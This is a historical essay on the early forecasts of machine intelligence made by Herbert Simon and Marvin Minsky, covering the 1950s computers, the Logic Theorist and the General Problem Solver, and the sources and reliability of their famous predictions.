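# Simon's and Minsky's early predictions of machine intelligence, and the hardware and software they underestimated

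## What computers and programs did the first AI researchers have?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. Between 1957 and 1970, two founders of the field, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, forecast that machines would match human thinking within a few decades at most. They based these forecasts on a handful of programs. The computers that ran them filled a room, and their fast memory held less text than a paperback.

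Simon (1916–2001) was a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. In 1952, while consulting for the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, he met Allen Newell (1927–1992), who had studied physics at Stanford and left graduate school in mathematics at Princeton after a year. Minsky (1927–2016), a mathematician, wrote a Princeton thesis on neural nets and went to Harvard before settling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the summer of 1956, Minsky, John McCarthy and two colleagues held a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The proposal for the workshop gave the field its name. Newell and Simon brought a theorem-proving program that they had already tried out by hand.

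Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his friend, traces the idea behind that program partly to Newell's work on a full-scale mock-up of an air-defence station. Newell had to produce fake radar pictures for it, and he and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer who became the third member of the team, got a punched-card calculator to print them. The marks on the paper stood for aeroplanes, and a calculator that could arrange those could presumably arrange symbols for anything else, including statements in logic. Researchers now call the approach that grew from this idea symbolic AI, in which people write the symbols and rules that a program reasons with.

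### The machines

The team worked on the JOHNNIAC, a computer that RAND built for its own use and named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It weighed two and a half tons, had 5,000 hand-wired vacuum tubes and cost $470,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *JOHNNIAC CPU*. The IBM 704 was a commercial machine, and dozens of laboratories, aircraft makers and military bases had one.

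Both machines stored information as bits, which are binary digits, each a 0 or a 1. Each bit had its own small magnetic ring, called a core. A pulse of current through the ring magnetised it one way for a 1 and the other way for a 0. The machines handled bits in fixed-size groups called words, and a word could hold a number or an instruction.

| | JOHNNIAC | IBM 704 with the largest memory |
|---|---|---|
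| Core memory, in words | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Bits per word | 40 | 36 |
| Core memory, in bits | 163,840 | 1,179,648 |
| Fixed-point additions per second | about 40,000 | about 42,000 |
| Fixed-point multiplications per second | about 2,500 | about 4,200 |
| Floating-point additions per second | not built in | about 12,000 |

The figures come from two entries in a survey of computers by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL), *JOHNNIAC* (1961) and *IBM 704* (1961). The last three rows show operations per second, which vary with the type of operation counted. Floating-point arithmetic stores each number as a fraction and an exponent, much like scientific notation. On the 704, a floating-point addition took 84 microseconds, against 24 for a plain one. IBM's manual for the 704, *704 electronic data-processing machine* (1955), gives a rate of about 40,000 instructions a second on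 most problems.

According to the manual, a word could also hold six characters of text. A full memory therefore held about 197,000 characters, perhaps a hundred printed pages, with no room left for a program. About half the sites that BRL listed had memories of only 8,192 words or fewer. Magnetic drums and tapes held more, but fetching a word from a drum took roughly a thousand times as long as fetching it from core.

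The JOHNNIAC figures slightly overstate the machine's speed in the years that matter most here, because RAND fitted a faster adding unit in 1957. An earlier edition of *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* lists an addition time of 15 microseconds, excluding memory access, while the later edition lists 10. That suggests the machine did closer to 33,000 additions a second when the team ran its first programs. The earlier edition also records that RAND shut the machine down from August 1954 to February 1955 to replace its 256-word memory with one of 4,096 words. Before then, it would have had almost no room for a list of theorems.

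The team also had to invent a programming language. Most programmers at the time worked on numerical problems and wrote in machine code or something close to it. Newell, Shaw and Simon devised the Information Processing Languages (IPL), which let a program build and rearrange lists of symbols while it ran. Memory was the constraint here too. *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), by John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, quotes Newell as saying that IPL-III, the version he liked best, was "so space intensive that you simply couldn't run it on the machines".

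### The Logic Theorist

Newell moved to Pittsburgh in 1955, planning to write a chess program with Simon. They looked for a simpler problem, tried geometry, and settled on logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logical axioms. Its second chapter proves theorems about statements built with "or", "not" and "if … then". Simon worked through their logic program by hand on 15 December 1955, and the program produced its first proof on the JOHNNIAC computer on 9 August 1956.

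The Logic Theorist program worked backwards from the theorem to be proved. An example is theorem 2.45 of *Principia*, which states that if "p or q" is false, then p is false.

1. The goal is: not-(p or q) implies not-p. The program goes through the axioms and the theorems already proved, looking for one that would yield the goal in a single step.
2. An earlier theorem has the form: if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A. With p in place of A and "p or q" in place of B, its second half is the goal.
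3. The goal therefore follows if the first half holds: p implies (p or q). This becomes a new, easier problem.
4. The program compares the new problem with its list and finds it there, as an earlier theorem. Read from bottom to top, the steps are now a proof.

The program had no way to pick out the right earlier theorem at step 2, so it tried each of its three methods for getting from a known theorem to a goal with each entry on the list in turn. By theorem 2.45 the list had five axioms and some thirty theorems, so one goal could take about a hundred attempts. Any attempt that partly succeeded left a new subproblem, which the program put at the end of a queue and later worked on in the same way. The search tree is the branching set of all the sequences of steps a program could try from its starting point. It widens at every level, and no computer can search all of it for a problem that is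 at all difficult.

Researchers were therefore interested in heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a program towards likely solutions without guaranteeing one. Working backwards is a heuristic because it keeps the search tied to the goal. The team tested several others on the Logic Theorist: trying simpler-looking subproblems first, discarding subproblems that were probably false, and giving priority to earlier theorems that had already proved useful. In his January 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky reported that these heuristics, singly or together, did not greatly improve the program's general efficiency. Some took nearly as much effort as they saved once the memory was full.

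The team gave the program the first 52 theorems of the chapter, and it proved 38. Most of the 14 failures came when it ran out of time or memory, but the team knew that it could never prove one of the theorems and suspected the same of another. The proof of theorem 2.45 took 12 minutes, enough time for more than twenty million additions.

The logician Hao Wang (1960) quoted those figures in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* to show that his own program did better. He had written it for the IBM 704 in the summer of 1958, without heuristics. It applied a systematic procedure from mathematical logic, which removes a formula's connectives one by one until what remains is plainly valid or plainly not. The program proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, most of it spent reading cards and printing. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds. The 704 had more memory than the JOHNNIAC but added numbers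 at about the same speed, so faster arithmetic explains very little of the gap. Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics by pointing to an exhaustive method that would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang objected that they had picked a particularly bad exhaustive method, and that their heuristics were a more elaborate tool than the problem needed and had still failed to solve it.

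Minsky defended the team, with reservations. He conceded that they might not have known of the better methods, but argued that they were studying how to solve hard problems in general and that the theorems were only practice material. He also argued that Wang's procedure made no use of earlier results, so it would slow down badly as problems grew, and that it never had to decide when to give up on a line of attack. This defense is fair but incomplete. Wang had already moved on to the next five chapters of *Principia*, where the logic is harder, and another of his programs proved about 85% of the theorems there in an hour. The Logic Theorist was weaker evidence than Wang's programs of what a computer could do in logic. It was important because of the claim that it solved problems somewhat as people do.

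### The General Problem Solver

In the summer of 1957 Newell and Simon studied the record of one person thinking aloud while working on logic problems, and drew from it a procedure they called means-ends analysis. Over the following years they and Shaw built it into their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). Everything in the Logic Theorist was specific to logic, but GPS separated the problem-solving procedure from the description of the task, so in principle one program could work on many kinds of problem.

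Laird and Rosenbloom explain the procedure with the example of a traveller who is at a university in Pittsburgh and wants to get to an office in Menlo Park, California.

1. Compare the present state with the goal. The difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles.
2. Look up an operator, meaning an action the program may take, that reduces this kind of difference. For 2,000 miles the entry is a commercial flight.
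3. Try to apply the operator. It fails, because the traveller is not at an airport and has no ticket.
4. Make the obstacle a subgoal: be at the airport, with a ticket. Then begin again at step 1 with the subgoal in place of the goal. The distance is now a few miles, and the entry for a few miles is a cab.

Once the subgoal is met, the program returns to the flight, applies it, and compares again. Only a short trip at the Californian end remains. The procedure calls itself as often as necessary, so a few general steps can produce a long and orderly plan.

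In his survey, Minsky goes through a similar logic problem that GPS solved, but one without the obstacle. The program starts from "S and (if not-P then Q)" and has to reach "(Q or P) and S". It first finds that S is on the wrong side of the "and". Its table lists a rule for changing position, which gives "(if not-P then Q) and S". The next difference is an "if … then" where the goal has an "or", and the table's rule for changing that connective gives "(P or Q) and S". P and Q are now in the wrong order, and a second change of position finishes the proof. The proof takes three comparisons and three rule applications, with hardly any search.

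GPS relied heavily on the table, which people had written. A programmer had to specify what counted as a state, which operators existed and which differences each one reduced. Newell, Shaw and Simon did explore ways for the program to learn some of this for itself. But GPS had no way to decide which facts were relevant, and for the traveller, much of the problem is solved once somebody has decided that location, tickets and money matter and that the weather does not. Simon also describes the program's tendency to go deeper and deeper into subgoals of subgoals, with no way for its upper levels to regain control.

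### What programs could do around 1960

Minsky opened his 1961 survey with an imaginary visitor to Earth who has heard computers called both prodigies and hopelessly dull. When the visitor looks for himself, he finds only a few machines doing anything with a claim to intellectual status. Some prove mathematical theorems "of rather undistinguished character". Others play games, "occasionally defeating their designers", or tell hand-printed letters apart. Minsky thought this was enough to justify great expectations.

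The better early AI programs were clever but narrow. Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program improved its judgement of positions by comparing its first estimates with the results of looking further ahead. Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester's geometry program checked a statement against a drawing before trying to prove it. At MIT, a student named James Slagle was writing a program to solve integration problems from first-year calculus.

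Chess programs were doing less well. The largest computers could look about six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and Minsky doubted that a program searching this far would play brilliantly if it judged positions simply by counting pieces. The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1957–58 used more selective methods, but according to Laird and Rosenbloom it never did remarkably well.

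Richard Friedberg's attempt at IBM to have a machine learn to program from scratch failed outright. The programs were very short, for tasks as small as combining two bits. The machine began with random instructions and became more likely to reuse those that had appeared in successful programs. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. After several improvements, it was still a little worse than chance. Minsky attributed the failure to the difficulty of assigning credit, because a program succeeds as a whole and rewarding its instructions one at a time does little to identify which of them mattered.

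All of these programs worked in small, closed worlds with exact rules, where a machine could check whether it had succeeded. Minsky admitted that his survey had not discussed language, or how a program should find what it needs in a large memory of facts.

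## What exactly did Simon and Minsky predict?

Fifteen months after the Logic Theorist produced its first proof, Simon told an audience in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He and Minsky later made several similar forecasts. Writers on AI have quoted these predictions ever since, usually as single sentences out of context and sometimes with the wrong date. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that hype about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate what some of the best-known quotations imply.

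| Date | Who | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | Simon, with Newell | A computer will be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics value; most theories in psychology will take the form of programs or statements about programs | November 1967 |
| November 1957 | Simon, with Newell | Machines will handle the same range of problems as the human mind | "in a visible future" |
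| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be able to do any work that people can do | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "within our lifetime" |
| 1967 | Minsky | Few areas of intellect will remain beyond machines | "within a generation", so roughly 1992–1997 |
| November 1970 | Minsky, according to a magazine; he denied it | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 |

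### The banquet talk of 1957

Simon spoke on 14 November 1957, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America's national meeting. Operations research uses mathematics to improve practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. Newell was joint author of the text, published early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In it, they explained the arrangement with a line from Genesis: the voice was Jacob's, but the hands were Esau's.

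The blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from the talk, most of which is about management. Simon calls a problem well-structured if it can be stated explicitly in numbers and solved by a known and practicable method. Most executive decisions are not like that. An executive drafts a sick-leave policy in words rather than numbers, nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system, and no computational method exists for most practical problems. Operations research had so far helped the clerk who schedules production more than the vice-president. Simon said that heuristic programs would let computers handle these less structured problems too. He said that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged to people alone, because programmers could now get any large, fast computer to show them.

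He called these "very strong assertions" and warned that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist found proofs. Another program designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music with what Simon believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina, the sixteenth-century composer, and "a competent judge" had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting. On the strength of these programs and the speed of research, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

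1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".
4. Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

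The prediction about psychology also circulates in an incomplete form. Conversable Economist's extract stops after "qualitative statements", which makes it a prediction that could hardly fail, since so many theories in psychology already consist of qualitative statements. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to an internet mailing list, Sullivan (1997) quotes the whole sentence, but counts from 1958, the year it was printed, which moves the deadline from November 1967 into 1968.

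Only the chess prediction can be tested with little room for dispute. Someone has to judge whether a theorem is important or a piece of music has considerable value, and Simon gave no method for counting theories in psychology. None of the predictions requires general intelligence, the ability to handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. For example, a program that only plays chess could fulfil the chess prediction.

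After the list, Simon said that he did not mean to surprise or shock anyone, and then made a larger claim. He said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon set no ten-year deadline for this, though he wrote "within ten years" into every one of the numbered predictions. Muehlhauser finds the meaning unclear, but thinks that, given what Simon had just said about chess and music, he seems to have expected highly general systems within a few decades. That seems right. The claim is also only about the range of problems, so a machine could fulfill it while handling many of them badly.

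The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in a letter to the journal. Simon and Newell (1958), in a *Letter to the Editor*, summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and addressed them one at a time.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In a 1960 essay about management, Simon wrote that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work that a man can do". This is his most quoted sentence on AI. The essay appeared in a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie Tech's business school, whose editors had asked him whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Simon used the essay again in a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, and many writers cite it from there. As a result, they often date the prediction to 1965 and its deadline to 1985, both five years too late.

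Simon began that sentence with the word "technologically" and the next one, which is usually left out of the quotation, with "economically". He was working out which jobs people would still hold, using comparative advantage, the principle that a job should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if somebody else would do it better. If a machine can process 100 invoices or clear two building plots in an hour, and a person can process five invoices or clear one plot, the machine is better at both. But in the time it takes to clear a plot, the machine could process 50 invoices, while the person could process only five. As long as machines are scarce, a sensible firm puts the machine on the invoices and the person on the plots.

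Simon's forecast for human work was mild compared with his claim about machines that can do everything. He expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage wherever the surroundings were rough and called for flexible handling. He listed some manual work, the control of machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine, and some face-to-face service jobs. He thought people would be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it.

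Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was talking about human-level AI, meaning a machine with general intelligence. This gives the context slightly too much weight. Comparative advantage still applies when the machine is better at every job, as it is with the invoices and the plots, so the passage doesn't weaken the technical claim. Simon also made that claim deliberately, since he noted that he had argued for it earlier in the essay. The passage does rule out the popular reading that Simon expected machines to have replaced human workers by 1980. It leaves open whether he meant one machine that could do any job or many specialized machines that together could do all human work.

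In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), a paper about the essay, the economist Richard Langlois quotes another passage, on where humans had the advantage in 1960. Simon put the brain first, as "a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", then the flexible use of the senses and hands, and then the legs, which carry the rest wherever it is needed. He forecast that by 1980 people would keep their advantage in only "some kinds" of problem solving, but would still have it in rough surroundings and in work that needs flexible hands. Simon apparently expected machines to gain on people faster at thinking than at physical work such as digging. Langlois finds that the essay's predictions about the division of labour hold up remarkably well, "perhaps unlike" Simon's better-known predictions about AI, the most famous of which is in the same essay.

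### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In his first forecast, in 1961, Minsky said that he was very optimistic about the eventual outcome of the work, and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He believed that Simon and his colleagues agreed. His forecast was bolder than Simon's because it named general intelligence and had machines surpassing people rather than only matching their range. It was also more careful, because he said "may" and, as he was 33, a lifetime gave the field about half a century.

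Minsky also made bets without dates. At a panel discussion the same year, he said he would bet that an IBM 704, the computer on which Wang had proved his theorems, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. He thought it could eventually do the same with handwriting. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, called these nice bets and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

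By 1967 Minsky had dropped the "may". On the second page of *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, a textbook on the theory of computing, he described a technological revolution in the mechanisation of thought that had begun with machines that played games, learned to play games, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. "Within a generation, I am convinced," he wrote, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

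Many writers quote only the end of that sentence, but "substantially solved" could mean almost anything. The earlier phrase, "few compartments of intellect", is more specific. Minsky expected machines to cover nearly all of intellect, with a few exceptions that he did not name, which is close to general intelligence. The deadline is looser, because a generation has no fixed length. At 25 to 30 years, it would have ended between 1992 and 1997. Of all the forecasts attributed to Minsky, this is the best one to judge him by, because he wrote it himself, in a book, and said that he was convinced.

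### The *Life* article of 1970

The shortest deadline appeared in *Life* on 20 November 1970, in Brad Darrach's feature about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. *Shaky, the first electronic person* reported that Minsky had recently told Darrach, "with quiet certitude", that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist "in from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Then it would start to educate itself. In a few months it would be a genius, and a few months after that its powers would be incalculable. Many of the other researchers Darrach asked thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and a common answer was "Give us 15 years".

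Minsky denied having said it. Daniel Crevier reports in his 1993 history of AI that Minsky issued a letter denouncing the article, and Pamela McCorduck mentions a long rebuttal in her history of the field. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". He said he had believed in realism at the time, and cited McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. This recollection is weak evidence, because it came more than a quarter of a century later, Minsky had good reason to disown the forecast, and Muehlhauser found no sign of him using McCarthy's remark before 1981. Muehlhauser did not have a copy of the rebuttal, so it is hard to know whether Minsky rejected the dates, the wording or the whole conversation.

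The people who built the robot are more useful witnesses. Darrach opens with a scene he says he watched, in which Shakey rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks into several rooms, finds a platform with a block on it, pushes a ramp into place, drives up and nudges the block off. Bert Raphael, whom Darrach names as one of the project's three heads, told McCorduck that Darrach saw none of this. He said the team was switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. He added that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. According to Crevier, the robot could barely manage a straight corridor.

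Some of Darrach's errors can be confirmed without anyone's testimony. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He also wrote that, with the right devices and some basic instructions, Shakey could roam the moon for months without a signal from Earth and decide for itself to lay plank bridges over crevices.

Other parts of the article fit badly with the forecast. Darrach reported that the robot understood about 100 words of written English and that computers were "still in nursery school" with ordinary language. That autumn Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert had begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Minsky would have needed extraordinary confidence to expect a machine to read Shakespeare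 within three years while planning to spend two of them on nursery rhymes.

A document that Minsky signed a few weeks later is a better guide to his opinion at the time. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) asked for money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the part of the US Defense Department that funded their laboratory. They wrote that AI techniques were already "quite advanced by human performance standards" on puzzles, games and other problems cut off from the rest of the world. But on tasks that require any understanding of space, time or people's desires, they said, programs "hardly approach the competence of a small child".

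The proposal does not settle whether Minsky made the forecast in *Life*. It describes the programs of 1970, and he could have thought them worse than a small child and still expected very fast progress. Applicants for funding also have reasons to stress how much work remains. Still, he signed it in December 1970, which makes it very hard to believe that he forecast three years and fairly hard to believe that he forecast eight. It is sensible not to cite the *Life* quotation as Minsky's words, although nobody can rule out that he said something like it to Darrach, perhaps as a joke or with conditions that Darrach dropped. His 1967 sentence is enough to show that he was far too optimistic. Two other often-quoted remarks, that the brain is a computer made of meat and that computers might keep us as pets, appear in the *Life* article and should be treated with the same caution.

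### How typical were they?

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, also gave near dates for machine intelligence. He gave four sets of them in eleven years, and Muehlhauser quotes them all. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that somebody would build one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

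In 1962 he named a single year, 1978. He argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a human baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. He estimated the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 dollars, with an error of one either way in the exponent, or about $500 million within a range of $50 million to $5 billion.

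Good then wrote about a more ambitious target, the ultraintelligent machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined it as a machine that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do intellectually. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. The paper came out in 1965, but he had finished the first draft in April 1963, so this opinion is almost as old as his earlier guess of 1978. He wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". In 1970 he predicted that it would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved back some 15 years in the eleven years since his earlier guess, although part of the change may reflect the harder target. Unlike Simon and Minsky, he usually gave a margin of error.

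The evidence of McCarthy's early expectations is weaker. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of "a fully intelligent machine in a decade", and that this had seemed plausible at the time, but his account is second-hand and was written 25 years later. Muehlhauser still guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were much like Simon's and Minsky's, partly because McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had turned out harder than the founders thought. By the 1970s, McCarthy was giving estimates of anywhere from five to 500 years.

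Other published forecasts were more cautious. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners in the meantime. He allowed about 15 years for that partnership, but added that it might last 10 or 500.

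The first known survey of expert opinion on when machines would match human intelligence dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's work on machine intelligence, reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). The survey polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's calculation, 27% of those who answered said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for a forecast and that all anyone could do was collect samples of subjective opinion.

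Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and puts their median answer at 50 years, which would have been 2022. Almost all later surveys, up to 2015, gave a shorter wait. The median may be too high, because the respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, and someone who thought 35 years might have picked 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a rough three-way split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so few people seem to have chosen anything shorter than 20.

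A researcher who agreed in 1972 with Minsky's 1967 prediction would have expected success in 20 to 25 years, and perhaps a quarter of the poll's respondents were about that hopeful. Simon's date of 1980 was by then only eight years away, and hardly anyone in the poll seems to have expected human-level machines so soon. The dates in *Life* would have been even more extreme.

The poll cannot show what researchers believed in 1957 or 1960, before they had seen how the early programs turned out. The only evidence from those years comes from the very few people who chose to publish a date. A later collection of published forecasts has just five that the first AI scientists made before 1971. Muehlhauser points out that the vast majority of early papers in the field contain no timetable, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have felt less urge to write about it.

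## Why did they expect success so soon?

Simon and Minsky never set out their whole case for early success in one place, but what they wrote between 1957 and 1970 supports a reconstruction in four steps:

1. Programs already did things that seem to need intelligence when people do them, and research was moving fast.
2. Intelligent behaviour rests on a few general principles, which researchers could find in chess or logic as easily as anywhere else.
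3. The human mind is a fairly simple processor, and its behaviour looks complicated mostly because the world is complicated.
4. Once a program could improve itself, it would soon do most of the remaining work.

Each claim had some evidence behind it, and if all four had been true, a forecast of a few decades would have been reasonable.

### Clever programs from a young field

Simon relied on a handful of programs in his 1957 talk. Minsky had more evidence when he wrote the last article in *Information* (1966), Scientific American's special issue on computers. By 1963 researchers had published some 900 relevant papers and books, and doctoral students at MIT had written programs that looked much more like thinking than a proof in elementary logic did.

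One of the students, Thomas Evans, took his problems from college admission tests. In each problem, the solver had to choose which of five figures completed the analogy "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to ?" His program worked from lists of the points and lines in each figure.

1. It worked out where the parts of each figure lay: inside one another, above or to the left.
2. It looked for a change that would turn A into B, such as moving a rectangle from inside a triangle to outside it.
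3. It matched the parts of A with the parts of C, and looked for an answer that changed C in the same way.
4. If no answer fitted exactly, it dropped details from the rule until one did, and chose the answer that needed the fewest concessions.

Evans's results suggested that the program performed at about the level of a tenth-grade pupil, aged 15 or 16.

Daniel Bobrow's program, Student, solved algebra problems stated in English. In one problem, Mary is 24, which is double the age Ann had reached when Mary was Ann's present age. Student wrote the equations 24 = 2(A − X) and 24 − X = A, where A is Ann's age now and X is the number of years since then, and answered that Ann is 18. Minsky thought the program was probably better than the average person at such problems and credited it with "a basic capacity for understanding anything at all".

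That was generous, because Student got much of its English from a list of substitutions, such as "2 times" for "twice" and "plus" for "years older than". Another problem gave the gross and net weights of a ship and asked for the weight of its cargo. Student had to ask the operator how to calculate one from the others, and even then it had to guess that "its net weight" and "net weight" meant the same thing.

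Minsky admitted that every program worked only in a narrow area, and that nobody could combine them into a versatile one because they represented objects and ideas in such different ways. But he attributed their limits to the field having been short of people, time and computer capacity until recently. Evans had stopped work when his program outgrew the machine's core memory. A problem that took the program several minutes would take a few seconds with the very large memory that MIT had just installed.

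This was a sensible argument in 1966. About 30 experiments, usually two or three years' work each, had produced everything Minsky described, and more people with bigger machines could presumably produce much more. The argument fails only if the next problems are much harder than the last ones. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT had already raised that possibility. Burck's *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) quotes their comparison of AI researchers to pioneers at the edge of a new continent. The pioneers had tested their axes "on twigs", so in principle they could cut down any tree, but some trees might be several miles thick.

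Burck reported that Simon stood by his ten-year forecasts with three years left, although no chess program yet played much better than an advanced novice. Minsky told Burck that a machine able to hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, and might never come if they loafed.

### The same principles everywhere

Many of the founders thought the same principles lay behind tasks as different as proving theorems and drafting a sick-leave policy. Unless they do, a program that does the first tells us very little about how to write one that does the second. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and the historian Pamela McCorduck recalled, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that the first researchers had faith that whoever understood the essence of great chess would also have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". The proposal for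 the Dartmouth workshop, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes in an essay on the field's origins, started from a related conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

The General Problem Solver was an attempt to build such principles into one program. Minsky also argued from how the field had developed. Newell and Simon's group at Carnegie wanted to model human behaviour, while his group at MIT wanted to build intelligent machines, with little concern for how people think. In Scientific American he called it significant that the two approaches had produced closely parallel results.

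The groups' discovery of the same methods would have been more significant if they had worked independently. Their founders had met at Dartmouth and mostly chose the same sort of problem, with exact rules and a clear test of success. McCarthy had developed LISP, the language Evans and Bobrow used, from the earlier languages of Newell, Shaw and Simon. Researchers who share tools and prefer the same kinds of problems tend to find the same methods.

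Anyone who knew chess players also had evidence against the idea. Some brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional, and many brilliant people play badly. Feigenbaum and McCorduck dismissed this as hindsight, but it was just as true in 1957. A person who learns chess has to use abilities that evolved for other purposes, so playing well is some evidence of those abilities, but a programmer can leave them out of a chess program. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes McCarthy's similar later view that chess programs capture some human abilities but depend on "the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". Most problems outside games branch far more widely.

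### The ant on the beach

Simon made his best-known argument that the mind is simple in 1969, in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (3rd ed., 1996). An ant walking home across a beach takes a path so winding that a drawing of it would be hard to describe, but the ant is only heading in one general direction and turning aside for obstacles. The path's complexity comes from the pebbles and ridges. Simon proposed that people, considered as systems that behave, are also "quite simple", and that most of the apparent complexity of their behavior reflects their surroundings.

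Simon limited his hypothesis to thinking, leaving out what he called glands and viscera, though he believed it was true of the whole person. He also said that an ant's complexity at the level of cells and molecules did not matter, because his hypothesis was about the ant's behaviour.

One of his examples was the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The other nine letters can be matched to the nine remaining digits in 362,880 ways, but nobody tries them all. D + D makes 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries into the next column. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, which can only happen if E is 0, or if E is 9 and a 1 has carried in. T is already 0, so E is 9. A few more steps of the same kind give 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. The solver makes one small inference at a time, in an order largely determined by the puzzle.

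Simon added psychological evidence that people have little choice but to work this way. They can keep only about seven familiar items in mind at once, and they need several seconds to fix a new one in long-term memory. Taejunomics (2012), a personal blog, summarises an experiment he used, in which Dansereau and Gregg had people multiply a four-digit number by a two-digit one in their heads. Arithmetic and memorising took up only part of the time. Much of the rest seemed to be spent retrieving numbers from memory, which suggests a system that does one thing at a time.

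If thinking consists of a few simple operations, carried out slowly on half a dozen items, then even the JOHNNIAC had more than enough memory and speed, and the only remaining task was to identify the operations.

Part of the trouble is that Simon had good evidence about deliberate reasoning and generalised it to all thinking. Puzzles and mental arithmetic are among the few things people do slowly and in order, and someone thinking aloud can report only what passes through their attention. Recognising a face or understanding a sentence happens too fast to report. Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser had made this point about pattern recognition in a passage that Burck quotes, writing that the basis of a person's classification is very often "unknown even to himself".

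A second difficulty is that Simon counted what people have stored in memory as part of the environment. That makes the processor simpler, but it doesn't reduce the work of building a machine, because somebody still has to supply the memory, whereas a real ant's beach already exists.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) used Simon's ant passage as an example of how science deliberately distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as a complete account. His criticism is too sweeping, since every model leaves something out and Simon had said what he was leaving out. A more useful criticism is that Simon left out most of what turned out to be difficult.

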